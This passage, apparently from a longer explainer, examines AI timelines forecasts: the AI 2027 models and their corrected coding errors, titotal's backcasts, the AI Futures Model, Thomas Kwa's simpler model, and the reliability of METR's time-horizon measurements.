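The reply also does not cover ordinary measurement error. If METR's tasks were easier than it believed, the true starting horizon might have been 3 minutes instead of 15. This error would lower every model's horizon by about the same factor and leave the observed doubling time unchanged, so there would be no reason to shift the curve. The exponential runs would then need 11 more months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the superexponential runs would need less than two. In those runs, the date depends almost entirely on the doubling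 time and on d, the doubling difficulty factor, as the 15-nanosecond test correctly showed despite its unrealistic scenario.

Lifland accepted part of the criticism. In a version dated May 2025, he set the chance of superexponential growth to start at 25% and rise as horizons lengthen, because he considered the arguments for it stronger for long tasks. By titotal's reading of the code, about 90% of runs eventually become superexponential, but most begin with exponential growth and accelerate later. For that reason, titotal objected that the recent speedup in METR's data could no longer support the curve. The new version relies more openly on theory, and its quality depends on the strength of the theoretical case for d below 1.

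### How corrections moved the forecast

The May version also changed how the simulation handles research. In the original, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland replaced this with a rule that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress, so steady improvement requires ever more effort. This change alone delayed the median forecast by 13 months in the time-horizon-extension model and by 8 months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Making superexponential growth depend on the time horizon added five months to the time-horizon-extension median and took one month off the benchmarks-and-gaps median. New assumptions about computing power and the number of researchers had no effect on the time-horizon-extension median. Altogether, the changes delayed the median by 18 months for time-horizon extension and 15 months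 for benchmarks and gaps.

A remaining error in the code had overstated AI's help with research in the middle of each run, and fixing it added about nine months. With all the corrections, the time-horizon extension median under Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the changes came from suggestions by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and the forecasters paid each of them $500.

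The forecasters described revisions of this size as normal in a young field. They cited an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, whose median for transformative AI moved from about 2040 to about 2030 after corrections to some key inputs. They also noted, correctly, that 30% is still a substantial probability. But the median moved by 27 months without any new information about AI, and the simulation's interval could not reflect the risk of such a change. Random draws vary the numbers within a fixed set of equations, so the interval leaves out the chance that an equation is wrong. Lifland had allowed for that chance in his own median of 2030, and the corrections have so far supported his caution.

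### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced both simulations with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

The main change is in how the model represents the automation of AI research. Time horizons still depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a company can raise it by buying more chips or finding better algorithms. The old simulations measured effective compute in months of progress at the 2024 pace. If the first doubling of the horizon requires τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the second requires dτ, the third d²τ, and so on. A horizon of one working year is 12 doublings above half an hour,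 so reaching it takes 12τ orders of magnitude if d is 1, 7.9τ with Lifland's median of 0.92, and 5.7τ if d is 0.85.

Each simulated year repeats a feedback loop. More effective compute lengthens the time horizon and allows AI to do more of the coding. The combined human and AI work and the computing power available for experiments determine how much research gets done. That research improves the software, which raises effective compute again. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the loop can slow down as well as speed up. Because computing power and the number of human researchers are separate inputs, a forecaster can estimate what would happen if investment slowed in 2029, which isn't possible with a straight line fitted to METR's data.

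With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, nearly five years later than the old model's superexponential run. Its builders attributed about two years of the delay to weaker effects from AI help before coding is fully automated, and about a year each to revised horizon inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting experiments as a limit on research. Most of the delay came from rethinking the model, but about seven months came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the builders had expected.

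The forecasters' own medians had also moved later during 2025. FutureSearch reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, attributed his change to better models and slightly slower progress than expected. The medians then moved earlier in early 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
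|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

Most of the 2026 change came from new measurements. METR's larger set of tasks showed a faster trend, and new models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project listed this half-month difference first among the inputs that make the two forecasts differ, and Lifland suggested that Kokotajlo gave less weight to a return towards the older, slower rate. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change in how he interprets the measurements removes 1.6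 doublings from the forecast.

Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project described two serious weaknesses in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and researchers disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate. The group therefore added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. One is based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

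A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the starting uplift were only 1.2, it would take 33 months. The threshold is less uncertain than in the time-horizon method, but the starting point is harder to measure.

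The three methods gave similar dates, and the group's medians moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods agreed "independently", since he had chosen the inputs before seeing the results. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and each method feeds into the same model of computing power, staff and research. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his own uplift inputs.

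The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A third forecaster on the team thought the model was too confident even on that assumption. His results from the model were a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%.

### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated, with 33 parameters, and too dependent on the parameter d. He found that changing d could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. Kwa built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours.

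The model has two equations. The first gives the rate at which software efficiency, S, improves:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so when f is 0.9, each of those tasks gets ten times as much human attention. The exponents α and ζ set how much research benefits from more labour and more computing power. The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find.

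The second equation gives the fraction of tasks automated:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

C × S is effective compute, E is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is the S-shaped function METR uses for its success curves. A larger v means each gain in effective compute automates more work.

Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. He also made three deliberately cautious assumptions: growth in capability is not superexponential, AI never automates all the work, and abundant AI labour on one task cannot make up for a shortage of human labour on another. Even so, the median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032, given as mid-2032 in one part of the note and late 2032 in another.

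A rough calculation using the middle of each range gives a similar date. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow about two-million-fold, which takes 5.7 years at the January 2026 pace of 13-fold a year and ends in autumn 2031. The full simulation's date is only about a year later, so its feedback loop does little to bring the date forward. Automating 99% of tasks multiplies the human labour available for each remaining task by 100, but because α is only about 0.2, this makes research only about 2.5 times as productive (100^0.2 ≈ 2.5). The growing difficulty of finding improvements can largely cancel out that gain.

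The date depends most on β and v. Kwa reported that raising β to 0.9 would move the median to 2034. Changing v alone would push it beyond 2036 only if effective compute had to grow more than 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. He concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. He describes the inputs as educated guesses taken from other timelines models and from asking around, and his schedule for computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. The two models could therefore agree because they share the same mistaken assumptions.

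The simpler model makes it easier to see what researchers should measure. Kwa proposed estimating f from controlled trials of how much AI speeds up work, and v from repeated trials over several years. He also wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but thought this was probably infeasible. The model mainly describes the effects of automating AI research, and there was very little automation to observe before 2025.

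## Backcasts: running a forecasting model into the past

In June 2025, titotal tested AI 2027's time-horizon model against the past by running the simulation backwards from its starting date. The result led to the discovery of the coding error that had overstated AI's help with research. It also started an argument about how closely a model of the future should match the past.

### Stepping the simulation backwards

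When the simulation starts in April 2025, AI help speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.05, so the first simulated day adds 1.05 days' worth of progress. titotal reversed the time step. The first day back removes about 1.05 days' worth of progress, which slightly lowers the speedup factor for the day before, and the process repeats for each earlier day. The horizon on any earlier date follows from how much progress the simulation has removed by then.

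A backcast runs a model into the past without fitting it to historical data. The AI 2027 forecasters chose their inputs to describe 2025 onward, so the backcast was not guaranteed to match earlier years.

titotal gave two reasons for thinking the test fair. The year 2025 has no special place in the equations, so someone who started the simulation in 2022 should get the same relative speeds. The forecasters also believed that AI had begun to speed up research before 2025, and their equation for that speedup should therefore describe those years too.

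### A speedup factor below one

With Jurkovic's median inputs, the model's speedup factor is about 1.1 in 2025 and about 0.6 in 2022. titotal calculated that this would require progress to be 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated in the forecast's appendix that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

The conflict is larger than it appears from these numbers, because titotal's chart showed the overall pace, which is the average of the algorithmic factor and 1. An overall pace of 0.6 therefore requires an algorithmic factor of only 0.2. A factor below 1 also makes no sense by the forecasters' definition, which compares research with AI help to research without it, because researchers in 2022 could ignore an unhelpful AI and work at their normal speed.

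titotal also worked out how this had happened. The forecasters had entered 1.1 as the present value, apparently expecting that this would build their 3% to 30% estimate into the model. But the equation fixes the factor only at the start and at the superhuman coder, and lets it shrink towards zero in the past. To get 1.1 in 2025 and 1 in 2022 from the same equation, one would have to lower the superhuman coder's factor to 1.17. Jurkovic had entered 5.5.

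The horizons also did not match the historical record. titotal found that the superexponential path did not fit METR's data at all, and that the exponential path was closer but still did not fit well. Lifland and Kokotajlo repeated the test with Lifland's inputs and got similar results. Because titotal had used only the median of each input, they also checked typical runs from the full simulation, but these made little difference.

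### The interpolation bug

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the problem to the rule that fills in the speedup factor between the start and the superhuman coder. If x is the fraction of the required progress completed, the published code used

factor = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x

with Lifland's medians. Halfway, this is the geometric mean of the two end values:

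√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply the same rule to the part of the factor due to AI, which is the factor minus one:

factor = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^x

Halfway, this gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Under the intended rule, unassisted human research is a constant 1 and only AI's contribution grows. This reflects Lifland's view that going from a 5% speedup to 10% is about as hard as going from 50% to 100%. Negative values of x in the table represent the past.

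| Fraction of required progress (x) | Factor in the published code | Intended factor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 (April 2025) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 0.75 | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 1 (superhuman coder) | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Both rules give the same result at the start and the end, so checking the inputs could not have revealed the error. The error is obvious in the past, where the true answer has to be close to 1. It also affected the forecast, because the code exaggerated AI's help throughout the middle of every run. The published code shortened a wait of P months to 0.52P, while the intended rule shortens it only to 0.65P. With Lifland's medians, the correction lengthens an exponential run from 42 months to 53 and a superexponential run from 22 to 28. In the full simulation, the correction alone moved the median nine months later.

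The forecasters have fairly persuasive evidence that Lifland intended the new rule from the start, though a reader might suspect that they chose it because it gave a better backcast. Their best evidence is that the original code stored the speedup inputs as the factor minus one, which would be an odd choice for someone who planned to interpolate the whole factor. The forecasters conceded that their write-up was not precise enough to show what Lifland intended. The new rule is also more sensible than the old one.

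They then tested the corrected rule against estimates of how much earlier AI systems had sped up research. Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three junior researchers with the AI Futures Project supplied the estimates before anyone looked at the new backcast. The result fell within the range of uncertainty, but this is a mild check because nobody had measured the speedup.

A smaller flaw remained in the starting factor of 1.1. The model counts progress in months at the 2024 pace, but the forecasters estimated that AI was already speeding up research by 3% to 8% during 2024. Relative to that year, the starting factor should have been between 1.02 and 1.07. titotal had made the general point that only relative speeds matter in this equation.

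### How the fix changed the two horizon backcasts

The correction improved one horizon backcast and worsened the other. The table shows one run of each type, calculated with Lifland's median inputs. For comparison, the second column gives the horizons on the two curves titotal fitted to METR's data. These curves nearly coincide over this period.

| Years before April 2025 | Fitted to METR's data | Exponential, with bug | Exponential, fixed | Superexponential, with bug | Superexponential, fixed |
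|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 seconds | 35 seconds | 24 seconds | 86 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 4 | 4 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 22 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |

The bug made the model simulate past research as too slow. In the superexponential run, the six years before April 2025 contained only 49 months of progress, so the horizon did not shrink enough as the model ran backward and ended up ten times too long. With the bug fixed, those six years contain about 72 months of progress, and the backcast stays within a factor of 2.5 of the fitted values.

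The exponential run's doubling time of 4.7 months is much shorter than the historical seven months, so its horizons should shrink too quickly in a backcast. The bug hid most of this effect by slowing past progress in the backcast. After the correction, the backcast fits METR's earliest three models much worse, although the forecasters found that it fits models from 2024 onward better.

The forecasters attributed much of the corrected superexponential run's match to luck, since they had not run a backcast before publishing. They wrote that they would have noticed the bug if they had. A good match can come from two errors that cancel, as it did in the exponential run before the fix, so it helps to check the speedup and the horizon separately.

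### The graph that did not come from the model

Many readers had judged the model's match with history from a different curve. That curve appeared on the AI 2027 website, in a note on why a superhuman coder might arrive in early 2027. It passed close to METR's measurements and kept rising to time horizons of years. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's drafts, later shared a version of it as AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo posted a version that included a new AI model's result. He described the result as consistent with the group's superexponential prediction but warned that it was far too early to call.

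titotal found several problems with the graph. It placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest systems in METR's data. Its caption gave each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the forecasting model used 10%. The spacing of the doublings did not even match the caption. Going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, and going from 16 to 30 seconds took about a year, a drop of roughly a third.

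Lifland confirmed to titotal that the simulation had not produced the line, which he had meant only as a rough illustration. He then compared the line with simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does, and agreed that it did not represent them well.

The forecasters later found another coding error, which explained the odd spacing. Their code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so a horizon of 8 seconds would go to 64 seconds and then to 4,096. The resulting line rose faster in 2025 than almost all the simulated runs, though it reached a similar level by the start of 2027. A corrected line, which makes each doubling of the horizon 15% easier as intended, lies well within the range of the runs.

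They apologized for the error and agreed that they should have either plotted a real run or labelled the line clearly. Plotting one had been on Lifland's to-do list before the deadline. They still thought titotal exaggerated the mistake's importance. The graph was meant to show the path of events in the scenario, and its caption did not attribute the line to the timelines model. They also argued that the mistake had weakened their case. The model's typical run had lower horizons in 2025 than the published line, so plotting it would have made the new results look like stronger evidence for short timelines.

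They are probably right about the direction of that error. But titotal mainly objected that people would see how well the line matched the data and credit the model with the match. At the time, the model's own superexponential path missed the data badly. The forecasters also accepted that the new results had been minor evidence and bore more on the speed of doubling than on whether growth was superexponential.

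Omitting GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the graph made the match look even better. The forecasters told titotal that they had dropped both systems because their time horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal asked why GPT-3's 2-second horizon was not meaningful if GPT-3.5's 8-second horizon was. When a later version of the graph included both omitted systems, the line fit visibly worse. There may be good reasons to distrust the early measurements, but readers can weigh those reasons only if the graph shows the points.

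### How much a backcast should count

titotal, a computational physicist, wants a model to have either "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation" before people base decisions on it, and thought this one had neither. A modeller with a well-supported theory could therefore survive a poor backcast. titotal expected most of METR's data to fall within the model's 80% range, but objected that the real history should not be an edge case of a model that claims to describe the same process.

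Lifland and Kokotajlo think backcasts are useful but constrain a forecasting model only weakly. There are few data points, and each is noisy. METR also combined three sets of tasks with different properties and different people setting the human times. Results for systems before GPT-3.5 depend on a set of very short tasks, and they give those results much less weight. Even if the data were better, the trend could change. They apply the same standard to evidence in their favour, treating the slight upward bend in METR's data as weaker support for superexponential growth than their theoretical arguments.

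Discounting the early systems removes most of the test's power. Two years back, all four backcasts in the table are within a factor of 2.5 of the fitted value, but six years back, the highest is about 400 times the lowest. Someone who ignores the oldest systems has no strong reason to reject or trust any of the four.

The past data constrained at least one of the forecasters' later choices. When Lifland estimated task difficulty for the next version of the model, a comparison of weeks-long and years-long projects implied a doubling difficulty factor, d, of about 0.7. He rejected that value partly because it backcast poorly. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and no AI help, it would put the horizon six years earlier at about 32 seconds, some 40 times the fitted value. He settled on a median of 0.92.

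In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with titotal on the speedup and with the forecasters on the horizons. He called the speedup objection "technically correct". He argued that AI help could have grown by only 10% from 2022 to 2025 and still grow much faster later, because an AI agent may be of little use until it crosses some threshold of ability. But the model had no such threshold, so he concluded that it needed reworking.

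Zvi thought the superexponential curve for horizons described a future change, so nobody should expect it to match the past unless the forecasters had designed it to. This would be a good defence of a model in which acceleration begins at a stated horizon. He suggested such a change himself, with acceleration starting once horizons reach at least several minutes. But the original model applied the superexponential rule from its first day and gave no reason for starting there, so it is fair to test the model against the past.

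Zvi also objected that titotal was holding a forecast about people and technology to the standards of physics. He and the forecasters both argued that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that an imperfect model is a better guide than a guess. That is a reasonable case for publishing the model and using it alongside other evidence, but it does not justify a speedup factor of 0.6, which the forecasters themselves said was wrong and which could be fixed without better data.

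### Misfits that follow from a belief and misfits nobody intended

The exponential backcast should miss the early data, because the forecasters chose a recent doubling time shorter than the historical one. Six years contain 15.3 doublings at 4.7 months each, but only 10.3 at seven months. The difference of five doublings should make the backcast about 32 times too low. After the bug fix, it is about 40 times too low, so the forecasters' belief in a recent speedup accounts for nearly all of the misfit.

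This moves the argument to whether the speedup is real and will last, which cannot be settled with old data. titotal did not object to forecasters treating the recent rate as the new normal, as long as they stated that assumption clearly. The write-up had not stated it, and the forecasters later added a note that they were extending the present doubling time as a long-term trend. Stating the assumption in advance matters because a modeller can explain away almost any poor backcast by claiming afterwards that the trend had changed.

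The speedup factor of 0.6 had no such explanation. None of the forecasters believed that AI had slowed research in 2022, and the factor contradicted their own written estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that the speedup backcast deserved more attention for this reason, even though there were no measurements to compare it with. The superexponential misfit was also unintended, and the same correction removed most of it.

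The backcast was less conclusive for the benchmarks-and-gaps model. When titotal extended its horizon curves back from the date of RE-Bench saturation, Lifland's exponential curve was far from METR's data, as if AI progress would stop for two years and then resume at its old level. The forecasters replied that the curves and data were not directly comparable, because this model measured horizons against top experts, who finish tasks faster than the people METR timed. Adjusting for that would raise the curves about fivefold. They acknowledged that the exponential curve would still fit poorly, which they again expected because of its short doubling time. The superexponential curve would fit recent systems better but those before 2023 worse.

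The group's later AI Futures Model starts its simulation in 2012, and the forecasters used backcasts of AI's help with research when choosing its equations and inputs. Lifland told AXRP that the historical run also sets the rate at which software improvements become harder to find. He found it somewhat odd to fit the superexponential parameter to the past, since his belief in eventual superexponential growth hardly depends on past data, but he still gave the fit some weight. These changes make an error like the interpolation bug easier to catch, but they also make a good match with history less impressive than it would have been in 2025, because the forecasters have now used that history to build the model.

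## How accurate the data points are

Fitted curves and backcasts both use METR's time horizons as the historical record, but each horizon is an estimate that depends on the tasks METR chose, the people used to time them, and the formula that converts passes and failures into hours. Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

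### From passes and failures to hours

METR's success curve makes an AI's chance of passing a task depend only on the human time, t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

With natural logarithms, rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any level of reliability p, where h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If S is the share of an AI's attempts at a task that pass, the fitting program chooses the h and β that maximize the sum, over all tasks, of

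w × (S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p))

The fitted values make the observed results most probable. Each task's weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. This implies a β of about 0.6, which means its success rate falls slowly as tasks lengthen.

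METR calculates the confidence interval for a time horizon by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. However, it treats the times humans took to complete the tasks as exact.

### METR's audit of its own method

In March 2026, METR published an audit of these calculations. The suite had about 230 tasks, and none took people more than 30 hours. The audit was prompted by a mistake METR had just corrected in the regularization, a penalty meant to prevent overfitting. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It had tended to raise the horizons of strong AI systems and lower those of weak ones, so it had also made progress look slightly faster than it was.

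The assumed shape of the curve also affects the horizon estimate. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. These failures are so improbable under a steep curve that a few of them make the fitted curve shallower. With no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the long end, the shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

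METR then tried other reasonable curves. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, and one used the same slope for every AI. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the other families. The curve with a shared slope predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each AI adds more noise than information.

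The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within about threefold of a task's true length. Where METR has no usable timing, a researcher estimates the length, and 80% of those estimates are within about fourfold. Averaging reduces the error, and METR's noise model implies that 80% of averages of four successful timings would be within about 1.65-fold.

Even after averaging, the longest task lengths are likely to be overestimates, as in any noisy list, and this inflates the horizons of the most capable AI systems. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%. METR also used a method called SIMEX, which adds increasing artificial noise to the task lengths, records how the horizon changes, and extends that relationship back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, but METR could not rule out a reduction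 anywhere from zero to 60%.

The table shows some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Several entries are calculated from the percentage changes METR reported.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Same slope for every AI | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
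| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |

A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so an AI might have seen those tasks in training. Removing them changed most 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from four RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed 0% to 50% of its attempts at them, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the scores are genuine and that the horizon fell so much because so few tasks determine it for the leading model.

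All of these results fall within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. Most of the corrections lower the 50% horizon, but at least one raises it. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, even though someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer to finish. When ErnestScribbler took these failures into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Kwa said METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. A forecaster therefore shouldn't apply only the downward corrections and treat the result as the true horizon.

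### Where the suite runs out of hard tasks

To measure an AI's horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. In May, it estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or 19 months of progress at one doubling every seven months. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

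The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the chart for failing to separate models that plainly differ in ability. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. The overlap overstates the problem a little, because errors that the two models share partly cancel when the models are compared. The post also makes a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that the chart cut off the upper part of Claude Opus 4.6's interval and so hid the possibility that the model was a year ahead of the trend.

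METR had already tried to measure longer time horizons by updating its task suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The update lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. However, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

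This revision was what cut the doubling time for models released since 2024 from 109 days to 89. For Claude Opus 4.5's successors, which needed about five more doublings to reach a one-month horizon, this moves the date forward by about 100 days. The new suite lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones:

| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
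| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Over the 29 months from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the old suite gives 4.7 doublings and the new one 5.9. METR also changed the software that runs its tests, but found that this had only a small effect. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

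The revised doubling time since 2023 was within the old margin of error. This is only mildly reassuring, because the margin describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

In November 2026, METR extended its measurements again in an update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Such tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but the times humans need to complete them are estimates, and METR can no longer score all of the tasks automatically.

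### Whether each doubling is an equal gain

A chart of doublings is easiest to interpret if each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, started from the version of METR's curve in which all AI systems share a slope:

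log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here α is the ability of a particular AI, and β is the same for all AIs. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve made from smoothly joined pieces. The curve can get flatter or steeper but can never fall. Every AI shares the same f, so f converts human time to difficulty for AI.

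The second model also gives each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below what its length would suggest. It allows for similar results within a family of tasks and between repeated attempts at one task. In 83% of cases, an AI passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running an AI eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on eight different tasks.

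To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both spline models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to be certain. The three methods gave almost the same curves for the most capable systems.

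The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For an AI, a 20-minute task in METR's suite is typically not much harder than a 4-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look equally large on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Neither their methods nor METR's use release dates to estimate horizons, so the formula alone cannot create the trend. They also found that their ability scores, α, once rescaled, matched METR's chart more closely than their own horizon estimates did, accounting for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

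The blog post *How to game the METR plot* reports a similar result. It recovers the exponential trend by calculating horizons using only each AI's overall success rate, the task lengths and a fixed slope. The post concludes that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from METR's formula. This overstates the result, because the horizons would have stopped growing if success rates had stopped rising. But the calculation shows that a horizon is largely an overall score converted into hours, and the conversion depends on the tasks in the suite.

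For forecasters, the conversion matters most above 30 hours, where METR's suite had no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line there. If difficulty rose more slowly, a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in the horizon, which would look like superexponential growth. If it rose faster, the horizon could appear to stall while ability kept improving.

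### Objections to the tasks and the human timings

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's method is too flawed to rescue. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. Kwa and colleagues had already listed the main differences from real work. A program scores the tasks, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely limited, single mistakes rarely do much harm, and the environment doesn't change on its own. Kwa and colleagues also rated each task's "messiness", or how much it resembles difficult real work. No AI passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

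METR also found that AI scores substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. Kwa adds that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests a gap in real work too, reporting about 46% success on internal research tasks lasting two to four hours.

Kwa says this is difficult to fix. AI companies can train their models on any task that a program can grade, so the models become especially good at the kind METR uses. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to make tasks that are more realistic than the companies' training tasks.

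Witkin's second objection concerns the people whose work was timed. Most of the tasks lasting more than a minute came from a set called HCAST, for which METR recruited testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The original study used 286 successful timings for 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. Testers earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. Witkin argues that most testers could therefore earn more by working slowly. Recordings also showed that on 5-to-15-minute tasks, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

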